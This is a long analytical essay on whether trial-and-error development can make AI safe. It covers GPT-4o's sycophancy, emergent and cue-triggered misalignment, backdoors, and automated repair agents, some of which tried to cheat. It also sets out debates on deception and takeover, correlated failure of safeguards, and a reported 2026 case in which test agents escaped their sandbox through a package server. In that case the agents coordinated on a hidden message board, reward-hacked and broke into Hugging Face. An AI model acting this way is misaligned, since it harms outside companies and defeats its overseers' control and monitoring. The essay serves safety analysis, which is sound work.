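GPT-4o's sycophancy seems to have resulted more from a lack of care than from the limits of what was known. Researchers had published work on sycophancy in 2023, OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI could have made a sycophancy test part of its release process. It would have been much harder to predict that these particular changes to the model would combine so badly.

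By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison found that account thin, but Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's later, longer account to a good report on a computer outage.

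| OpenAI's response | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Patch |
| Restore the previous model | Patch |
| Adjust training to discourage sycophancy | Patch |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Practice |
| Let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the figures look good | Practice |
| Give more weight to testers' impressions | Practice |
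| Let volunteers try some updates before release | Practice |
| Improve evaluations and user trials, and test models against the published guidelines | Practice, if OpenAI follows through |
| Announce even small updates and list their known limitations | Practice (reporting) |

None of these is a theory, because OpenAI cannot use them to calculate which combination of rewards will cause the next problem. The most useful may be the rule that testers' impressions can stop a release. Like a safety factor in a steel joint, it could prevent a failure that nobody has identified. It works only if OpenAI is willing to delay a popular update because of a vague complaint, which it was not in April 2025.

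### Bad code and bad characters

In the sycophancy case, the model did more of something that its reward had encouraged. Emergent misalignment is stranger, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that nobody trained. (Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend.) Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. They discovered this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

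Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for a cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the result and got similar ones by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

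The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the numbers inside a model into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked out about 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then strengthened each one and watched how the model behaved.

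Ten features had an especially strong effect. One was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better.

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. When developers train it on bad advice, imitating a malicious character is an effective way to produce more of that advice, but the model also takes on the character's other habits.

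Wang and colleagues also found that further training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour on their test. They warned that light training might not remove other kinds of misalignment.

Their study gave an early sign that reward hacking could have similar effects. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks passed the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, linked reward hacking in training to wider misalignment. They also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may hack the reward on a coding task. Developers hope that the model will then not learn the behaviour as part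 of a generally bad character.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this remedy and two others can leave misbehaviour hidden. They tested models on ordinary questions and then on similar questions with a cue from the harmful training. The cue was a mention of the sea or fishing for models trained on recipes, and an instruction to format the answer as Python code for models trained on code.

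| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations had a similar result. Inoculation prompting stopped the misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but the misbehaviour could return when a prompt resembled the inoculation statement, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues think Anthropic's training is closer to those conditions. They also found that code requested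 for educational purposes, which had seemed harmless as training data in the original findings, produced misalignment when the test questions contained cues from that training.

### How well the explanation predicts new cases

The persona explanation has had some predictive success. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although their ordinary test still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared on that test when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in one of the models that had learned to cheat. The researchers acknowledged that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what behaviour to look for and were examining a model after a short, narrow round of training.

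Other results are hard to attribute to a malicious character in the training data. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes training models on unusual but harmless preferences, one set about beauty and the other about excrement. The data contained no malicious character, yet the resulting models gave misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the time, similar to the 4 per cent another study found after training on malicious code. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a still less obvious source of misalignment, number sequences written by a model trained on insecure code. Training another model on these sequences could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

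Some of the evidence may also depend on details of the experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so large changes in behavior may not show up in that rate.

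Developers therefore have a plausible mechanism and a promising warning signal, but not yet a theory like the one for bridge flutter. They cannot calculate how much bad data is safe, and nobody seems to have predicted the hidden cues before testing for them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model may learn different characters for different contexts, which fits their results, but developers cannot use this idea to work out which contexts to check.

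### Automated repair

By 2026 AI agents could search for repairs much faster than people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described a system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of attack on a model's safeguards. Later that year, in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

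Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes and saw how the model scored on three to five benchmarks. They then shared the result and tried again. The researchers measured success on each benchmark as:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a repair raised a model's rate of good behaviour from 40 to 85 per cent, it closed three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so the overall score was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected repairs that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

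The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The repairs also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence than a rise in the score the agents were trying to raise. They suggest that, for these failures, finding a cause and making a lasting repair, the third and fourth steps of iterative design, may be easier to speed up than they once looked.

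The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. The agents also tried about 150 methods and kept the best one, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing a result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of many quick attempts than for the agents having better ideas.

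Monitoring found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 records, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts.

A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), still describes the agents' results as reliable, but its more modest title drops that word and refers only to failures that researchers have already characterised well. Agents given only one benchmark did not find repairs that carried over to other benchmarks. The study did not test whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it measured abilities in only three areas, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

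Fast repair can help once somebody has found an unknown failure and built a good test for it, but it does much less to find the failure. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, but it had released the new one because no test measured sycophancy. In 2026 Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the break-ins. A repair tested only on known benchmarks could make matters worse if it left the kind of hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that, in research that is harder to check, people and AI agents may miss the same errors and become wrongly confident that a model is safe.

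Rare failures are hard to find even if developers know what to look for. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them would get such an answer each week.

Researchers could test more directly whether repairs help with unknown failures by letting agents work on nine kinds of failure and then measuring a tenth kind that was left out of the work. The unseen benchmarks in the August study were a weaker test, because each measured the same kind of failure that the agents were trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also propose training a system on the failures of past models to forecast those of the next generation. Developers could check its forecasts against existing models if they kept those models' results out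 of its training data.

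## Whether trial and error can work when a failure may be hidden or fatal, 2022 to 2026

Automated repair does little about unnoticed failures and nothing about one that kills everyone. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the worst failures of advanced AI would be hidden or fatal. If they would be, developers cannot rely on trial and error. It may still work if weaker systems show the same faults first and do only limited harm.

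### Where the loop could break

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth begins with the premise that iterative design works in most technical fields. He argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if they can see its problems and fix them. If AI does kill everyone, he thinks the most likely reason is that iterative design failed somewhere, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail. The table matches his reasons for failure with the conditions for iterative design.

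| Reason | What happens | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Abilities jump suddenly, and the first system after the jump has to be right at once | The lesson carries over |
| Deception | The system behaves well so that people will not correct it | Somebody notices |
| Hidden problems | Training removes the signs of a fault and leaves the fault | Somebody notices |
| Not knowing what to look for | Nobody asks the question that would reveal the danger | Somebody notices |
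| Not being able to judge a warning | People hear rival explanations and cannot tell which is right | Investigators find the cause |
| Getting what we measure | The system learns to exploit each improved measure of what people want | The repair lasts |

To explain how problems become hidden, Wentworth imagines a software company that pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers fix some errors but stop the program from reporting others. He thinks training on human preferences works the same way, because it rewards answers in which people see no fault. Training can hide problems like this even if the model is too simple to deceive anyone deliberately.

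In his example of not knowing what to look for, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the user shares the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not have prompted anyone to.

An AI adviser could suggest the right questions, but people might not be able to check its advice. Wentworth pictures a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to choose between them. He could make some powder himself, but only by following instructions from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

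Wentworth's historical case is leaded gasoline. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of exhaust would do to a whole population. It made people less intelligent and more aggressive. However, people had long known that lead was poisonous, and governments eventually banned it from gasoline. Trial and error took decades, but it worked because the harm was survivable. Wentworth accepts that organisations have always hidden problems from themselves without wiping out humanity, but he thinks this is only because twentieth-century technology made humanity hard to wipe out. His argument therefore depends on failures that are both hidden and too large to survive.

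One commenter objected that Wentworth had divided the possibilities too sharply into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has 100 faults, and training repairs 80, hides 15 and leaves 5 in view. The developers see a 95 per cent improvement when the real one is 80 per cent. They are overconfident, but the model is still much safer unless one of the hidden faults is fatal. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway to keep their customers, so alignment researchers add little by working on them. He put the probability close to 1 that iteration alone would fail to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work.

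### The first critical try

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time somebody runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out what works within a hundred years.

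Yudkowsky gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not carry over:

- Developers cannot train a system by letting it try lethal actions and marking them wrong. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour extends to dangerous ones.
- A more intelligent system has more options, and a problem that an early patch suppressed may return.
- Some problems may have no reason to appear early. A system cannot take a real chance to overpower its developers until it has one.

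Deception matters especially because a system capable of it can hide other problems. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of alignment problems would naturally first appear after deception does.

Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in weak models. Yudkowsky thinks this would be enough only if they forecast every dangerous problem, reproduced each one realistically and found solutions that still worked later. If there were 20 such problems and researchers had an independent 95 per cent chance of handling each correctly, they would get all 20 right about 36 per cent of the time. (These figures are illustrative, not his.)

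He also does not think developers can stop at weak systems, because somebody else would soon build a stronger one. He compares a system powerful enough to prevent others from doing so to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review of the book quotes a passage describing a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

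The book's chapter "A Cursed Problem", which has an online supplement called *Resources for Chapter 10*, compares this problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground but cannot reach it to replace a part after launch. Once a reactor's chain reaction crosses a narrow threshold, it can grow faster than the operators can respond. Attackers search a computer system for the rare cases its designers overlooked.

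These comparisons are better evidence that the problem is hard than that failure is nearly certain. Space engineers have lost probes, but some first attempts have worked, and after each loss there was still a team on Earth to investigate. AI could be worse in this respect, since a fatal failure would leave no such team.

The argument does not depend on AI rapidly improving itself. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their main scenario about AI systems that cannot improve themselves much. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that gradual progress still takes developers from failures they can observe to failures that kill them. That is true, but the transition is harder if a lot changes between the last safe system and the first dangerous one.

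### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, accepts much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers may get only one critical try and that powerful AI could permanently take control from people. He also agrees that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

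But Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn from failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models that show alignment failures, and they can try to understand the inside of a network well enough to meet standards they currently miss. In his view, having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

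He answers several of Yudkowsky's points, arguing that developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow instead of jumping from a weak system to a strong one. A system that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity would tend to lose out in training, which rewards impressive work. He also expects AI systems to be able to help with alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, since checking a proposal is usually much easier than inventing it.

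Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, they will reach the later problems only after solving it, when they can observe those problems without being deceived. This works only if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, because a team that wrongly believed it had would be in the position Yudkowsky fears.

Experiments with planted faults provide some evidence on whether trial and error can work when a failure is hidden. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a backdoor, so that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a trigger. Three standard kinds of training, including training on human preferences, could not reliably remove the backdoor, even when combined. The researchers learned about a hidden failure without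 waiting for a disaster, but they had planted it themselves and so knew which trigger to try.

The over-optimisation law is better evidence that measurements can carry over, because it held well beyond the experiments it was based on. But nobody had tested it on models that could manipulate their judges.

Someone who watched a bridge deck only on calm days would see no sign that flutter could destroy it, however slowly the wind later rose. Scanlan and Tomko's measurements on small models could give a warning, because air pushes on a model deck in much the same way as on a real one. Christiano has to assume that researchers can make comparable measurements on weak AI systems and that the results will hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky has to assume that something important changes as systems get stronger and that researchers will probably fail to foresee it. Neither has a theory that settles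 how well results from weak systems carry over.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published around March 2025, explains why the company changed its mind. It had expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and thought people could practise for it only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought that releasing them gradually would teach developers how to make each next one safe and give society time to adapt.

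OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also suggested it might restrict dangerous future models to trusted users or release only the models' outputs. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company had said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the new page favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would work poorly for the failures Wentworth describes, because hidden problems produce no such evidence.

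MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objected that "continuous" progress follows a predictable trend but need not be slow. OpenAI expected AGI to change the world more than it had changed since the 1500s, with the effects starting within a few years. Suppose a company needs six months to find, understand and repair a new kind of failure, while its models' abilities double every four months by some measure. Even on a smooth trend, the models will be nearly three times as capable by the time the repair is ready.

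The MIRI author also criticised OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help align superintelligence, which the company admitted was "not yet proven". Nobody knows whether an AI system would be able to solve alignment before it was able to cause a catastrophe. The author argued that OpenAI should have to prove its assumptions before relying on them.

OpenAI later gave a practical example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions and could stop a session. When it replayed some of the tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably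 more misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is good evidence that limited release can expose failures before they spread. OpenAI noticed the problem, survived it, found some causes and tested a fix. But in at least one case the model openly described how it was getting around a restriction, so staff did not have to uncover a deception. The replay also tested failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the company published this account in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

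### Could a cooperative system help to correct itself?

Max Harms studies corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, he replied to Wentworth with a thought experiment. He imagined many copies of a mostly corrigible AI system, of roughly human ability, working together while people controlled how many copies ran, read their reasoning and studied the network's inner workings. He asked whether a very careful team could iterate from there to a fully corrigible system.

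Harms thought the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but he saw no proof that it had to. He reduced Wentworth's reasons to three dangers and made rough guesses at the chance of each ruining the project: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility means. The chance of avoiding all three was then:

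0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

The calculation assumes that the dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success is higher, up to 30 per cent, because a project that escapes one danger is more likely to escape the others.

Harms hoped that a mostly corrigible system would search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth answered that training can reward reports that sound as if they came from such a search, but cannot directly reward the search itself, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compared the problem to testing whether a student understands algebra, where each harder test the student passes without the teacher in the room is some evidence of understanding, even though the student might have found another way to cheat.

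Wentworth doubted that such indirect evidence is much use in practice, because he thought people are usually wrong about what they are measuring. He thought some fields avoid this problem through other feedback, such as customers who recognise a bad product, while fields without such feedback mostly don't make progress or only appear to. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet and the early tests of defensive distillation support his warning. Engineers later corrected both mistakes, though they corrected the Comet's only after two fatal crashes.

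### Can several safeguards cover for one another?

Another reply to the sceptics is that no single method has to be perfect. OpenAI's 2025 page describes stacking several layers of protection, all of which would have to fail before anything serious went wrong. Suppose there are three safeguards and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases:

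0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that some shared condition, such as a model that can recognise when it is under test, occurs 5 per cent of the time and defeats all three. If each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, it must fail in 1 out of 19 of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail together is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501

This is about 5 per cent, or fifty times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it. Adding a much less reliable safeguard, which fails 30 per cent of the time but is unaffected by the shared condition, would reduce it to about 1.5 per cent. Testers could easily miss the shared weakness, because if their tests never included that condition, they would see all three safeguards fail together only about once in 6,900 trials.

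Dung and Mai examined how far real techniques share such weaknesses. They chose seven:

- training on human feedback
- training on feedback from another AI system
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty
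- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among AI helpers and uses the results to train a stronger system
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals

They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |
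| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, with 1 unclear |
| The model becomes deceptive early in its development | 4 |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | 4 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3, with 1 unclear |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2, with 1 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest of these techniques, but they share the first five weaknesses, so using all three may add much less safety than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering work better together, since only the first condition might defeat both. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether that condition holds. Dung and Mai judge only Scientist AI to be unaffected by it, but they expect such a system to be less capable than ordinary models for the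 foreseeable future, so companies may not want to build it.

Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements highly exploratory. They did not measure how often any condition occurs, so nobody can use the table to calculate a real version of the 5 per cent. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and other outside controls, which may fail for different reasons. Still, their analysis and the history of redundant aircraft parts and software versions make it hard to assume by default that the techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai recommend research on techniques with different weaknesses, even if each is less reliable on its own.

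### What evidence would favour each side

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for making a case that evidence cannot refute. They published the critique on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they identify a real difficulty, because both sides expect people to survive the failures of weak systems.

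An observation is most informative when optimists and pessimists disagree beforehand about its probability. Suppose the optimists had given a 99 per cent chance that no AI would cause a catastrophe by 2026, and the pessimists 95 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe would then favour the optimists by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04, and barely change anybody's opinion. If the two sides gave 80 and 30 per cent chances that a particular repair would survive in the next generation of models, its survival would favour the optimists by about 2.7 to 1.

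| What researchers could check | Result favouring trial and error | Result favouring the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the next model's failures | Most failures match the forecasts | Serious failures appear that nobody forecast |
| How a new kind of failure begins | In a mild form, in a weaker model | Already severe when first noticed |
| Repairs in stronger models and new settings | They continue to work | The old behaviour returns |
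| Searches for faults that somebody else planted | Searchers find nearly all of them | Many remain hidden |
| Tests of several safeguards together | Joint failures are about as rare as independence predicts | The safeguards often fail together |

The results so far are mixed. The automated repairs of August 2026 worked on somewhat larger models, but Dubiński and colleagues found that fixes that seemed to work could leave misbehaviour that returned with the right cue. OpenAI's tests missed failures in its long-running model, but these appeared during limited use, while the company could still pause the model.

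Forecasting may be the most useful of these tests, because developers can repeat it with every new model. Christiano thought in 2022 that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many bets to people with views like Christiano's. Before a model's training ends, either side could now publish forecasts of which failures will occur, how severe they will be and which safeguards will miss them.

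## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and what was changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, and work through many steps without human help. The case is a fairly direct test of iterative design, because OpenAI had already noticed an early form of the failure. It had repaired the server involved and restarted its tests only a few days before the break-in.

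### From a missing file to a break-in

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work. Instead, it isolated each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents fetched the software packages they needed from an internal server running Artifactory, and many of them shared one login.

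OpenAI believed that this arrangement kept the agents off the internet. However, the server itself could reach outside, and agents found ways to use it as a go-between. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the server, the earliest known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there, asking other agents for a missing file |
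| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the server fails, and take it offline |
| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt server into use |
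| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |

The agent that left the note on 12 May could not open a file that its training task depended on. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

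Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents only after a separate alert on 19 July, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

### Why the first repair failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses the agents had used, and limited the requests agents could send to the server. This seems to have closed the old route, since three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. But the agents exploited a different weakness in the same program and were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server went into use.

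The repair removed the known weaknesses but did not show how many others there were. It also addressed only the server, although part of the cause was in the models. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack, an internal research prototype, during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and rebuilding the server did not change that model's parameters. On 8 July, agents running on this model started a new message board by putting their messages in folder names instead of files.

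The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had warned about this kind of repair when OpenAI described its problems with an earlier long-running model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), he argued that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly fixing only the latest symptom causes more problems later.

The failure was partly due to the limits of existing knowledge. Some of the weaknesses in the server were new discoveries, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. This excuses the events of May better than those of July. Sharing a login widely went against the ordinary security practice of giving each program only the access it needs. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders responsible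 for incident response did not realise this when they dealt with the next incident a week later. They restarted before anyone understood the cause, as did the officials who let the Comet fly again in March 1954. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### What the models had learned in training

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. In its internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

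(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Impossibility may not have been the only cause of these figures. Agents also tend to work longer on very hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI also found reward hacking, which it had known about since its 2016 boat-racing program. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted that as its answer and earned the reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past records and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

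A simple calculation shows why impossible tasks are so harmful in training. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on an impossible task always earns 0, while a shortcut that succeeds once in 100 attempts earns 0.01 on average, so training favours the shortcut. If the developers caught one attempt in ten and deducted 0.2 each time, the average would become:

0.01 − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.01

Cheating would then no longer benefit the agent. (The numbers are invented.) Developers also have to decide what counts as cheating. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, and that most of the cheating it found was as minor as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had noticed.

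OpenAI also tested how much difference its usual safeguards would have made. In preliminary experiments, models given the software and standing instructions of its public coding product tried to compromise outside systems less than 1 per cent as often as models given the simpler instructions used in research. The comparison is useful because both groups of models did the same kind of task, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, when it knew which behaviour to look for.

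### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

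Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about why hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had found a general way to produce correct answers. They did not rely on it because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked the company largely to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

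The right fix depends on what the agents are looking for. If they want solutions, developers can help by keeping those where the agents can't reach them. Agents that are studying the scorer might attack any system that seems likely to contain clues about it, so hiding the solutions would do little to stop them.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They reasoned that the results would be useful to the group, and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some had already ruined their own chance of success by running experiments for the others. These agents broke a limit they had already recognised, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's finding on fuller instructions.

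The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from their findings, though they state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

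They could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, including, it said, for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out a test like the one at Farnborough, where engineers tested another Comet in a water tank. The transcripts partly make up for this by recording the model's reasoning, a kind of evidence that engineers studying a broken joint don't have.

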